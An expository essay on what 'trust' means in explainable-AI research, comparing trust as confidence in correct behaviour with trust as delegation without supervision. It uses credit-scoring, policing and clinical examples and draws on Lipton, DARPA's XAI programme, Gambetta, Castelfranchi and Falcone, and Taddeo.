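# Trust in AI as Delegation and as Confidence: Definitions and What They Ask of Explanations

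## Why research on explaining AI talks about trust

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to tell people how an AI system works or why it produced a particular output. In this field, an explanation is the information people are given, such as a list of the factors that raised or lowered a score, an image with the decisive region marked, or a few sentences of plain English. Some explanations are for the engineers who build a system, and others are for people who must decide what to do with its output, such as a doctor with a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer with a credit score.

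Early AI systems drew logical inferences from symbols that a person could more or less read, and a trace of the inference steps could serve as the basis of an explanation. Machine learning systems instead build their own internal representations from data, and a person who inspects them usually finds only numbers.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) collects from the literature the reasons researchers want explanations. Some hope to use a model to find possible causes worth testing. Others want to check decisions for racial bias, or have in mind the European proposals for a legal right to an explanation. Trust comes first on Lipton's list, and he immediately asks, "But what is trust?" Writers on AI disagree on the answer. Some mean confidence that a system will behave as intended, while others mean handing it a task without supervising it.

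### Readable models and after-the-fact explanations

There are two quite different ways to give a person an explanation, and one is to build a model whose workings the person can follow. For example, FICO, an American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, and Lipton notes that its technical report cites interpretability as a motive for the choice. The method gives a weight to each input, such as the applicant's debt ratio, the number of late payments or the average age of the accounts. It then adds the weighted inputs to get a total *s* and turns that into a probability of repayment, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises as *s* rises. Anyone who has the weights can redo the sum for one applicant and see how much the late payments took off the total, so the model needs no separate explanation.

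How easily a person can follow a model depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person could work through every step of the calculation from the inputs and weights in a reasonable time. A regression with enough inputs fails that test, and so does a deep enough decision tree. He thinks a compact neural network could be easier to follow than either.

The other way is to leave the model as it is and produce an explanation afterwards. Suppose the bank replaces its regression with a large neural network that nobody can read. A separate program can take one refused application, slightly alter its details many times, and record how the score changes. It then fits a simple, readable model to those results, from which the loan officer learns that the debt ratio counted most against this applicant. LIME, a well-known method, works roughly this way. Ribeiro, Singh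 and Guestrin introduced it in a 2016 paper titled "Why Should I Trust You?"

The regression's weights directly produce its score, but the simple model only approximates the network, so it can be wrong about what produced the network's score. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation may still sound plausible. Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before giving an answer, but Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, cite evidence that this reasoning may misrepresent the actual reasons for the answer.

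### How trust became a stated goal

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a single funding programme. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, planned the programme in 2015 and published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in August 2016. The programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. It aimed to create techniques that let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An end user here is someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA's examples are an intelligence analyst, who has to know why an algorithm flagged some activity for investigation, and a test operator, who has to decide how to use an autonomous vehicle or aircraft in future missions.

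The call invited both kinds of explanation. Research teams could propose readable models, such as short lists of rules, or model induction, DARPA's term for probing an unreadable model from outside and inferring an approximate, explainable one. The call also suggested that programs might use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. This is an odd suggestion if the purpose is appropriate trust, since a plausible story may have little to do with what the system did.

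The technical part of the call doesn't define trust. The closest thing to a definition is in Gunning and Aha's 2019 progress article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Their list of measures includes "appropriate trust and reliance", which they explain as the user's ability to know when to trust the system's recommendations and decisions, and when not to. This explains "appropriate" but leaves "trust" undefined. Two of their diagrams suggest different meanings for the word. In one, a user who has received an explanation thinks "I know when to trust you", which seems to mean knowing when the system will be right. In the other, an operator reviews how an autonomous system behaved on a mission and then decides which future tasks to delegate to it.

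The word "appropriately" was sometimes dropped from the goal of appropriate trust. The abstract of *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective, says the goal was to enable users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" these systems. The omission was probably only for brevity. Still, helping people to trust a system differs from helping them to trust it only where it deserves trust, and the field has often drifted from the second aim to the first. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) finds this drift in the LIME paper itself. The LIME paper demonstrates an explanation that exposes a false causal connection behind a decision, which is a reason to withhold trust. Yet it describes the general benefit of explanations as "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively".

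Many papers assume that explanations raise trust. Visser and colleagues, following Kästner and her coauthors, call this the explainability-trust hypothesis. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes it as a common claim that is hard to examine without a definition of trust. In *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems*, Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 empirical studies of what influences users' trust. Seven defined trust, eight described it without defining it, and eight did neither. Since even studies about trust often leave it undefined, papers that mention it only in their opening paragraph, as a reason for building a new method, are unlikely to define it more often. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, also found no single agreed definition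 of "appropriate trust".

*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) compares two explanation studies that were both intended to measure trust. In one, highlighted images and example cases increased people's trust in a system's predictions. In the other, seeing an algorithm's inner workings helped people understand it better but did not change their trust, as measured by a survey scale. The two studies measured trust so differently that a reader cannot tell whether their results conflict.

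Many researchers do not test the claim on people. According to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), only 0.7 per cent of explainable-AI papers from the preceding decade had people evaluate the explanations. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences found a much higher share, one in five, perhaps mostly because the two surveys counted different papers. Trust nonetheless remains a motive for the research. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists the idea that explanations can calibrate users' trust among the field's false assumptions, which would have little point if researchers had abandoned it.

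### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Part of the confusion comes from using the word "trust" for three different things. Suppose a man goes away for a week and asks his neighbour to feed his cat. His trust is his attitude towards her. Her trustworthiness is a fact about her, whether she is someone who remembers to feed cats. His reliance is what he does when he leaves as if she will come. Each can occur without the others. He may trust a neighbour who is very forgetful, or rely on a neighbour he doubts will come because only she has a key. Philosophers have argued at length over what trust adds to reliance.

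The same distinctions apply to machines but are easier to overlook. Visser and colleagues define trust in AI as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies the attitude. They observe that a 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and coauthors describes *trustworthiness* as the confidence that a model will act as intended. But it is the person using the model who has that confidence.

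For example, a loan officer at a bank sees a score from a credit-scoring model for every application. The score estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and she then approves or refuses the loan. She is the trustor, the one who trusts, and the model is the trustee. Her trust in the model is her attitude towards it. The model's trustworthiness is its capacity to do what she trusts it to do, which is to give scores that match who repays. This capacity does not depend on her opinion of the model.

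A model's reliability can change even while the model stays the same. Lipton points out that people can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending as before. This raises their scores without improving their ability to pay. If enough of the bank's applicants do this, the scores will predict repayment less well, but an officer who doesn't know about it will trust them as much as before.

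She relies on the score when she acts on it, for instance by approving a loan because the score is high. She might do this with very little trust if the bank's rules require her to follow the score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a person who does not trust a system highly but has to rely on it. A person can also have some trust in a system and not rely on it. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. An officer with twenty years of experience could think the model rather good and still go by her own judgement.

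### Two criteria for trust

Setting trustworthiness and reliance aside still leaves open what the officer's trust consists in. Two answers recur in the literature.

Under the confidence criterion, a person trusts a system to the extent that they expect it to behave as intended, so the officer trusts the model to the extent that she expects its scores to be right. Atf and Lewis take this approach when they restrict their analysis to trust as "confidence and predictability".

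According to the delegation criterion, a person trusts a system to the extent that they hand it a task, or are willing to, without supervising it. Supervising means spending effort to check the work, either while the system acts or before anyone uses the result. On this view, the officer trusts the model to the extent that she lets the score settle an application without reviewing the file herself. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly describes trust as a user's willingness to delegate or to accept vulnerability, meaning exposure to a loss if the system fails.

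"Confidence criterion" and "delegation criterion" are descriptive labels for these two ideas, and many authors use neither term. Some definitions contain both ideas. The psychologists' definition that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995 is the most common one in Bach and colleagues' sample, used by four of the seven studies that defined trust. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on an expectation about what that party will do, and regardless of whether one can monitor that party. The expectation fits the confidence criterion, and the willingness to do without monitoring is close to the delegation criterion.

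Which idea of trust comes naturally also depends on the task. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) contrasts cooperative tasks, in which a person decides case by case how much to use a system, with delegative tasks such as autonomous driving, in which the person decides whether to trust the system as a whole. The loan officer who sees a model's score next to each file has a cooperative task. If the bank lets the same model approve small loans overnight without a loan officer, the task becomes delegative.

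Suppose the bank now adds an explanation to every score, a short list of the factors that counted for and against the applicant. The officer reads a few dozen of these, finds the factors sensible, and becomes more confident that the scores are right. She may still keep opening the files. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped them adjust their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Taking advice falls short of delegation, and one experiment with a program of that era cannot settle the matter for present-day AI. But it does show that people's confidence in a system can change while their willingness to take its advice barely does, which raises the question of whether an explanation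 that serves one kind of trust also serves the other.

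## Trust as confidence that a system behaves as intended

Under the confidence criterion, a person's trust in a system is the degree to which they expect it to do a particular thing it is supposed to do, in particular circumstances. One can write this degree as a probability between 0 and 1, where 1 means the person is certain the system will do it.

A claim about trust that leaves out any of the four is hard to assess. "The loan officer trusts the model" might mean that she expects its scores to predict accurately who repays among salaried applicants in an ordinary year. She may expect much less accuracy for self-employed applicants or in a recession, and she may have no opinion on whether the model treats men and women alike. The criterion also does not cover what she does with the scores, so if she expects nearly all of them to be right, she still counts as trusting the model a great deal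 even if she reads every file.

### Gambetta's probability

The idea is older than explainable AI. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust in the conclusion to *Trust: Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations*, a collection of essays he edited in 1988. For Gambetta, we trust someone when we think the probability that he will do something "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us" is high enough for us to consider cooperating with him. This probability is subjective, because it measures how strongly the trustor expects the action, which may differ from how often the trustee performs it. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) quote the definition in order to attack it.

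In Gambetta's definition, the probability that counts as "enough" depends on the stakes. Suppose the model rates an applicant as safe, and the bank would earn $1,000 if he repays and lose $9,000 if he doesn't. If *p* is the officer's probability that the model is right about him, the bank can expect to gain from the loan only when 1,000*p* > 9,000(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 0.9. If the applicant offers his car as security and the bank would lose only $1,000, *p* only has to be above 0.5. An officer who puts *p* at 0.8 could therefore trust the model with the second loan but not the first. Under the confidence criterion, she trusts it equally in both cases because she expects the same of it.

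However, Gambetta's threshold is only for *considering* cooperation. An officer who is willing to work with the model but checks each of its scores has already passed that threshold. Gambetta's definition therefore belongs with the confidence criterion, even though it involves a decision.

Gambetta's account also differs from the criterion in that the trustor expects something good for herself, or at least nothing bad. Similarly, *Contextual Trust* (2023) quotes an economics definition of trust as an expectation of positive, or at least non-negative, outcomes from what another party will do. But someone can expect a system to behave exactly as intended and expect no good from it. A loan applicant with a string of missed payments may be sure that the bank's model will do what the bank wants, which is to give him a low score. He has confidence in the model, but it would be odd to say that he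 trusts it with his application.

Computer scientists adopted the probabilistic reading partly because they needed to express trust as a number. Steve Marsh, who looked for a way to represent trust in computers, recalls in eCampusOntario's *Can We See It?* that subjective probability seemed a natural candidate, though he doubts that trust is really probabilistic. In *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009), one agent's trust in another is its estimate of how reliably the other will keep a promise. According to the paper, these estimates are entirely subjective, and calculating them requires some ad hoc choices.

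*Socio-inspired ICT* (2013) quotes Gambetta's remark that trust is a peculiar belief that rests on a lack of contrary evidence. He did not see it as simply a record of past successes. He also thought it could be rational to begin by acting as if one trusted, since otherwise one would never find out whether the trust was warranted. A bank with a new model is in this position. If its officers reject every applicant whom only the new model would approve, the bank will never learn whether those applicants would have repaid. An officer who approves a few of them as a trial is relying on the model before she has much confidence in it, so by the confidence criterion she doesn't trust it yet.

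### Other meanings of "confidence"

Some sociologists contrast confidence with trust. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) separates the two by whether a person considers an alternative. People who leave the house every morning without a weapon, and don't think about it, are in a situation of confidence. Parents who leave a babysitter unsupervised are in a situation of trust, because they could have stayed at home. If things go wrong, the parents will regret their own choice, while the person who had only confidence will blame something outside themselves. Luhmann says the distinction does not depend on how likely disappointment is.

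By his usage, a person who needs a loan in a town where every bank uses the same scoring model can have confidence in the model but cannot trust it. If another bank opens and reviews applications by hand, they have a choice, and their confidence may turn into trust without any change in how well they expect the model to work. The confidence criterion depends only on that expectation, so having a choice makes no difference.

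An essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001) distinguishes trust from confidence more sharply. In the essay, trust is what people need when they cannot predict what others will do and so cannot have confidence. An officer who could predict the model's behaviour perfectly would need no trust in it on this view, whereas by the confidence criterion her trust would be at its highest.

Engineers also use "confidence" for the score that many models attach to each output. An image classifier might label a scan as healthy with a confidence score of 0.97. A radiologist who has seen the classifier fail on scans from older machines may still think the label has no better than an even chance of being right. Under the confidence criterion, her trust is her own expectation. The 0.97 is part of the model's output, and she can take it into account or ignore it.

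### Confidence under the name of trustworthiness

Barredo Arrieta and coauthors' 2020 survey of explainable AI defines trustworthiness as confidence that a model "will act as intended when facing a given problem". Visser and colleagues think this definition fits trust instead. It does fit trust rather well, because it names an expectation, a system and a context. Gambetta makes a similar slip when he gives one explanation both for saying that we trust someone and for saying that someone is trustworthy.

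Many things besides a system's trustworthiness affect how much people trust it. Visser and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality predicted how much they trusted AI, and list culture and perceived risk among the other influences. If trustworthiness were the same as people's confidence in a system, a bank could make its credit model more trustworthy by hiring more trusting officers, and a vendor could do so by making the screen look better.

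Using "trustworthiness" to mean people's confidence in a model also makes it impossible to describe misplaced trust. To say that people trust a model more than it deserves, we have to compare their confidence with what the model can do. If "trust" and "trustworthiness" both mean confidence, everyone's trust is calibrated by definition. Yet people often trust untrustworthy models, as Visser and colleagues point out, and researchers who want trust to be appropriate need a way to describe those cases.

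Researchers still conflate trust with trustworthiness. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) makes trustworthiness one of two components of trust and derives it from the history of one agent's dealings with another. That history is good evidence of trustworthiness. But two banks with different histories of using the same model would derive different values for its trustworthiness, so each value can only be that bank's estimate of what the model is able to do.

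### What "as intended" leaves open

The words "as intended" are harder to interpret, because several people have intentions for the same system. The company that designed the credit model may have intended it to predict missed payments. The bank that operates it wants profitable loans, and a customer who often pays late can be profitable because of the fees. The officer who uses it wants help with the files she finds hard to judge. The applicant wants a fair decision. Any of them could be confident that the model will do what they intend and doubt that it will do what the others intend.

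Even a single person's intention may be something no test can measure. Lipton traces the demand for interpretable models to this mismatch between a model's performance on test data and the consequences of its mistakes in use. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring algorithm to find productive people while acting ethically and legally, but engineers typically cannot directly optimise a model for ethics or legality.

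Lipton's main example is a model that forecasts crime rates to help police decide where to send officers. He writes that we may trust the model to forecast accurately without trusting it to account for racial biases in its training data, or for its own effect in sustaining a cycle of incarceration by leading police to over-patrol some neighbourhoods.

A crime forecast can match police records and still misdirect patrols. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 offences a year, but the police record 40 in the first, where they patrol heavily, and 20 in the second. A model trained on these records forecasts 40 and 20, so the force keeps sending more officers to the first neighbourhood, records 40 and 20 again, and concludes that the forecasts were perfect. This result justifies confidence in the model if it is intended to predict police records, but not if it is intended to send officers where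 the crime is. Testing the forecasts against those records would not reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen without any bias. Lipton cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. In the data they did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs care most urgently, these patients would get less aggressive treatment and the prediction would no longer hold. So a doctor who rightly trusts the model as a summary of past deaths could still be wrong to trust it for triage.

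It also matters whether the person expects the system to do well on average or in the case at hand. A credit score of 80 per cent means that four in five of the applicants who receive it should repay. Suppose 1,000 applicants receive it and 800 repay, so that the score is exactly right for the group. Suppose also that 900 of them have long credit histories, and 747 of those (83 per cent) repay, while only 53 of the 100 recent immigrants do. A loan officer assessing an immigrant's application should have little confidence in the score, although the bank will find nothing wrong with it in its yearly review. The officer also can't tell from one applicant's repayment or default whether 80 per cent was the right figure for him.

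Visser and colleagues note that research on trust may concern one decision, a type of AI or AI in general. People asked in a questionnaire whether they trust "the system" must decide for themselves which of these is meant and whose intentions count. Two people can therefore report the same level of confidence while expecting different behaviour. One remedy, adopted in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, is to state the expected behaviour in advance, in what the paper calls a contract.

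### Does "trust" add anything to probability?

Suppose the officer can now say exactly what she expects of the model and how strongly. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that calling such an expectation "trust" adds nothing. Someone deciding whether to take a risk needs to know how likely each outcome is and what she stands to gain or lose. He saw "no obvious value added" in describing a decision made with this information as one of trust. He was criticizing writers such as Gambetta and the sociologist James Coleman, who he thought used "trust" and "risk" interchangeably.

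Williamson also thought that using the word "trust" for commerce did harm, because it makes commerce sound friendlier than it is and misleads only the innocent. He called calculative trust a contradiction in terms and wanted to keep "trust" for very special relations between family, friends and lovers.

The view of trust that Williamson attacked was well established in economics, his own discipline. According to Furlong's *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, economists use the term for a purely calculative theory of behaviour, in which people form subjective probabilities about what others will do. The theory assumes that people can attach such a probability to any future event. If that is all trust is, Williamson seems to be right, and his argument largely carries over to AI. Instead of reporting that explanations increased users' trust, a paper could report that users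 expected the system to be right more often. Readers would lose no information, and they might be quicker to ask whether the system was in fact right more often.

Castelfranchi and Falcone deny that trust is simply subjective probability, though they agree that the word would be redundant and even misleading if it were. Williamson discusses a case in which a girl is at risk of assault from a boy accompanying her. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine her anxious father questioning her brother, who goes to the same school as the boy. The father would ask about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, and he wouldn't care what colour the boy's car was. A theory that begins with the probability cannot explain why some facts about the boy should change it and others shouldn't.

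They also argue that people can arrive at the same probability from different beliefs. Success depends on the trustee, who must be competent and willing, and on circumstances, which must allow the trustee to succeed. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 76 per cent chance that the model will judge a self-employed applicant correctly. She may think that the model gets 95 per cent of these cases right when the income figures are correct, but that only 80 per cent of the figures are correct. Or she may think that 95 per cent of the figures are correct, but that the model gets only 80 per cent of those cases right. If the model always fails on wrong figures, both beliefs give 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. In the first case the bank should check tax returns before anyone enters the figures, and in the second it should retrain or replace the model.

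A loan officer can doubt a credit model in a way that resembles doubting a person's willingness, even though the model has no will of its own. She may suspect that the vendor earns a fee on every approved loan and has tuned the model to approve too many. The bank would have to address this by changing how it pays the vendor, since better income figures would not help.

Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people may make different decisions even when the overall probability of success is the same. Someone might rely on an able partner in a very hard task but refuse to rely on a doubtful partner in an easy one, or do the reverse. Castelfranchi and Falcone support this with imagined remarks rather than data, so it is a plausible guess about how people decide.

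A defender of Williamson could accept most of this and still not need the word "trust". The officer's beliefs about the income figures and the model are also expectations, and an economist can write them as conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a correct judgement given correct figures. An officer who had all these probabilities would know which remedy to choose without mentioning trust. The reply to Williamson succeeds against anyone who would reduce trust to a single number, but it is less successful in showing that trust is something other than expectation, since most of the beliefs it adds are expectations.

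In *Trust under bounded rationality*, Cugueró-Escofet and Rosanas (2019) object to Williamson on other grounds. They hold that trust without calculation makes sense essentially because human rationality is bounded, meaning that people can only know and work out so much. A loan officer can't list everything that might go wrong with a neural network and assign each item a probability. But her expectation can be vague and still count, because the confidence criterion doesn't require her to have calculated it. To find something in trust that no expectation could supply, one has to look at what the trustor does, as Castelfranchi and Falcone do in their own theory when they tie these beliefs to the decision to delegate a task.

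## Trust as delegation without supervision

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as the "mental counter-part of delegation". To delegate, in their sense, is to make someone else's action a step in one's own plan. Suppose a loan officer has forty applications to decide by Friday and gives ten to a junior colleague. Her plan now works only if he assesses those ten. Her trust is what she has to believe about him, and the risk she has to accept, to plan this way.

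"Trust" can mean a person's opinion of a colleague, her decision to rely on him, or the act of handing him her files. Her opinion comes in degrees, but her decision does not, because she either hands over a given file or keeps it. She can also think well of him for years without giving him anything to do. The confidence criterion concerns only her opinion, while the delegation criterion concerns her decision and her action.

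### The beliefs behind a decision to delegate

Castelfranchi and Falcone list seven beliefs that go into trusting someone with a task. The officer would believe the following about her colleague:

- competence: he is able to assess a loan application;
- disposition: he will actually do it;
- dependence: she needs him for this, or at least does better by relying on him than by not relying on him;
- fulfilment: the applications will get a proper assessment, thanks to him;
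- willingness: he has decided to do it and intends to;
- persistence: he won't change his mind or drop the files when something else comes up;
- self-confidence: he knows that he can do it.

The officer's trust *in* her colleague consists of her good opinion of his competence and disposition. Dependence helps explain why she may hold that opinion and still never delegate to him. In a quiet week, she doesn't need his help and can do all the files herself.

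The theory allows for trustees without minds, although the paper discusses only trustees that have them. If the officer gives the ten applications to a credit-scoring model instead, the beliefs about willingness, persistence and self-confidence do not apply. Disposition still applies in a simpler form, such as the belief that the model will run tonight as it did when the bank tested it. But Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that the trustor must have a mind, with goals and beliefs, because one always trusts another for something one wants.

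### From a degree of trust to a decision

The strength of these beliefs determines how much the officer trusts the model with a task:

degree of trust = credibility of opportunity × credibility of ability × credibility of will-do

Opportunity covers the circumstances, ability is competence at the task, and will-do is actual performance. For a human trustee, will-do is itself the credibility that he intends to act multiplied by the credibility that he will persist. "Credibility" here combines how probable the officer thinks something is with how much she trusts her own belief about it, but it is simplest to read it as a probability.

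Suppose she thinks there is a 0.95 chance that an applicant's income figures are correct, and a 0.90 chance that the model can judge this kind of applicant. She also suspects that the vendor sometimes changes the model without telling the bank, so she thinks there is only a 0.80 chance that it will work tonight as it did in the tests. Her degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684.

Whether she should delegate also depends on the stakes, as Gambetta's threshold does. Suppose a successful assessment is worth 10 to the bank, a failed one costs it 30, and leaving the application undecided is worth nothing. Delegation then has an expected value of 0.684 × 10 − 0.316 × 30, or about −2.6, so she should not delegate. If a failure costs only 15, the expected value is about +2.1 and she should. Her confidence in the model is the same in both cases, but by the delegation criterion she trusts it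 only in the second.

Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if they are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone assume. That assumption is doubtful for loans, because self-employed applicants, for instance, may have less reliable income figures and also be harder for the model to judge. By the officer's numbers, 50 of 1,000 applications have wrong figures, 100 are ones the model can't judge, and 200 are handled by a changed model. If these problems never fall on the same application, 350 assessments fail and 650 succeed. If they overlap as much as possible, only 200 fail and 800 succeed. With a loss of 30 per failure, delegation is worth −4 per application when 650 succeed and +2 when 800 do, so the overlap can reverse the decision. Castelfranchi and Falcone give a reason to expect some dependence when they observe that someone who trusts a person's abilities also trusts him to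 create opportunities and to cope with outside problems.

Their model also includes a separate limit on acceptable damage, which can rule out a choice with a favourable expected value, however unlikely the failure or large the gain. A task with a gain of 10, a potential loss of 50,000 and a failure rate of one in 10,000 has an expected value of about +5, but a bank that could not survive the loss would sensibly refuse it. Two banks with the same beliefs about the same AI model can therefore decide differently because one can absorb a larger loss.

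### Where supervision comes in

The officer might also hand over the file and then check the result. Castelfranchi and Falcone do not treat this as the opposite of trust. They say that delegation requires less trust in the trustee when circumstances are safe, and that strong trust in the trustee makes it reasonable to accept less outside monitoring. But they reject the idea that surveillance is a substitute for trust. A bank that audits its model every month still trusts the whole arrangement, though that trust rests less on the model and more on the auditors.

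Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, distinguish control that aims to prevent mistakes from control that aims to limit the damage after one. The bank uses preventive control when it warns the vendor that it will withhold payment for bad scores, and corrective control when it reviews large loans a second time before paying them out. They argue that a theory of trust is incomplete without a theory of control.

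Too little checking and too much checking both cause problems. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, an over-confident trustor may delegate to someone incompetent, fail to control him, or leave him choices he can't make well. A trustor with too little confidence misses good partners, wastes time on needless checks, and writes so many rules that the trustee can't use his own knowledge. They suggest that a trustor should stop collecting evidence about the trustee when the benefit to her decision no longer justifies the effort or expense of getting more. An officer who has compared 500 of the model's scores with the later repayments may learn little from the next ten. If she continued, she would be collecting more evidence than the decision needs, but they would not call her over-confident, even if her opinion of the model kept improving.

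### Trust as a property of a relation

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo made the absence of supervision much more central. She objected that earlier accounts, including Castelfranchi and Falcone's, covered only the trustor's beliefs and not how trust affects the trustor's behaviour.

Taddeo's main case is an electronic market in which some programs buy and others sell. These programs have no feelings or mental states, so Castelfranchi and Falcone might deny that they can trust anything. Taddeo chose them because their designers set their decision rules, which makes their decisions easy to describe. A buying program divides the number of a seller's successful actions by the total number of actions the seller has performed towards a similar goal, and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold has to be high enough that relying on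 the seller is better than acting alone. If the seller passes, the buyer can purchase without researching the seller first or supervising the sale.

*Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, a short 2017 paper by Taddeo, illustrates trust with an everyday example. Alice tells Bob that the grocery store down the road is closed for the day. Because Bob trusts her, he starts looking for another shop without walking to the store to check or asking how she knows. Trust affects how their communication goes. "Delegation without supervision characterises the presence of trust," Taddeo writes. A purchase can also take place without trust, but it takes more effort. Taddeo concludes that trust is a property of the purchase, which is itself a relation between the buyer and the seller. If A buys goods *g* from B, Taddeo writes the purchase as P(A, B, *g*) and the presence of trust as T(P(A, B, *g*)).

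Taddeo argues against treating trust as a relation between two agents because T(A, B) would mean that A trusts B with everything. Someone who trusts a seller on eBay would also have to trust that seller to be a good lawyer. This argument works against a relation that mentions only two parties, but the relation can also include the task, so that A trusts B with the sale. Castelfranchi and Falcone include it in their theory, where a person always trusts another about a particular action or goal. Taddeo's more distinctive claim, that trust reduces effort, doesn't depend on whether trust is a relation or a property of one.

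She expresses this claim as the equation *y* = (1 − 2*x*)³, where *y* is the level of trust and *x* is the share of its resources that the trustor spends on acting for itself or on supervising. A buyer that spends nothing on either has a trust level of 1, one that spends a quarter of its resources has a level of 0.125, and one that spends half has a level of 0. Spending more than half gives a negative level, down to −1, which represents distrust. The exponent can be any odd number, and a higher one represents a friendlier environment. With an exponent of 5, spending a quarter gives a level of only about 0.03, presumably because checking on someone in safe surroundings is a stronger sign of doubt. Taddeo chose the curve for its shape and did not fit it to observations, so the exact values mean little.

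Taddeo's programs also need evidence before they can trust. Two programs with no information about each other may do business, but she says they do so without trust, like Robinson Crusoe and Friday at first. The evidence can come from dealings with others, so a buyer can trust a seller on their first transaction because of the seller's record with other buyers, just as a bank might trust a model because of its results at other banks.

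### "Trust and forget"

Taddeo thinks modern societies could not work without this kind of delegation. Supervising every run of a machine learning algorithm would take so long that using one would not be feasible. But she also warns of a "trust and forget" dynamic, in which people stop noticing a technology they depend on until something goes badly wrong.

Her example is COMPAS, a program used in the United States to estimate how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45 per cent of the black defendants and 23 per cent of the white defendants as higher risk.

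Taddeo suggests that designers could remind people of the technology, for instance with a message that an algorithm has chosen their search results according to their profile. She thinks such measures are too piecemeal to be enough in the longer term. She wants rules that require meaningful human oversight, openness about how organisations use these systems, and clear liability for designers, providers and users.

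This proposal is in some tension with Taddeo's definition. If trust means not supervising, then human oversight reduces it, and "correct" trust must be less than complete trust. One way to ease the tension is to distinguish supervising each output from overseeing the system as a whole. A judge who compared every COMPAS score with the defendant's file would probably not have noticed the gap, since it appears only across many defendants whose later conduct is known. A court system could let judges use individual scores without checking them and pay someone to do ProPublica's kind of analysis every year. That would still take effort, so by her equation the court system would trust the program less than fully. She might well accept this, because she also says that too much trust can dissolve a system by leaving it without control.

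### Relinquishing control

One possible meaning of trust that Lipton considers is feeling comfortable "relinquishing control" to a model. He points out that this kind of trust depends on which cases the model gets right as well as how many.

Suppose a clinician and a model, working separately, judge whether each of 1,000 scans shows pneumonia, and both misread the same 100. If the clinician hands the task to the model, the hospital still has 100 errors, and if she rereads all the scans to supervise it, she finds nothing to correct because she and the model agree on every one. Lipton says that such a model may count as trustworthy in the sense that giving up control isn't expected to make the results worse.

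Now suppose the clinician and the model each misread 100 scans, with no scan misread by both. They then disagree on 200 scans, and one of them is right about each. If the clinician reviews these 200 and settles 150 correctly, the number of errors falls from 100 to 50. Supervision is therefore worth having here, provided that she settles the disagreements more accurately than a coin toss, which would leave about 100 errors.

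The model is right 90 per cent of the time in both situations, so someone who knows only this figure should be equally confident in the model in both. But the hospital loses nothing by leaving it unsupervised in one situation and may lose a good deal in the other. Overall accuracy is therefore poor evidence about whether to delegate, even when the stakes are the same.

Trustworthiness in this sense also depends on who would otherwise check the model. A model that makes the same mistakes as one clinician may make very different ones from her colleague, who could then improve on it by supervising. Whether giving up control is expected to make results worse depends on these errors, not on how comfortable the clinician feels. A clinician who has never compared her mistakes with the model's may feel comfortable giving up control when she ought to keep it.

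### Trust as efficient reliance

Many philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something extra, such as an expectation of goodwill. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) follows Taddeo and proposes treating trust as one of the properties of reliance. Ferrario argues that people want their reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient, and grounded in what the system can do.

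Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the system's correct outputs and goes by their own judgement when the system is wrong. Ferrario illustrates efficiency with a lung specialist who uses an AI system to tell whether X-rays show COVID-19. He relies on it as appropriately as his colleagues do, but puts in far more work. He compares the system's documentation with recent research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has an engineer build an interface that shows technical details of the model. It seems natural to say that his colleagues trust the system more.

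In Ferrario's account, trust measures this efficiency, and it can rise because the doctor monitors the system less or because he becomes more confident that its predictions are accurate. The first way agrees with Taddeo and with the philosopher Annette Baier's view that trust reduces the need for checking. The second comes from a 2023 paper by Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, in which trust increases with the gain a person expects from relying on the trustee, if monitoring stays the same.

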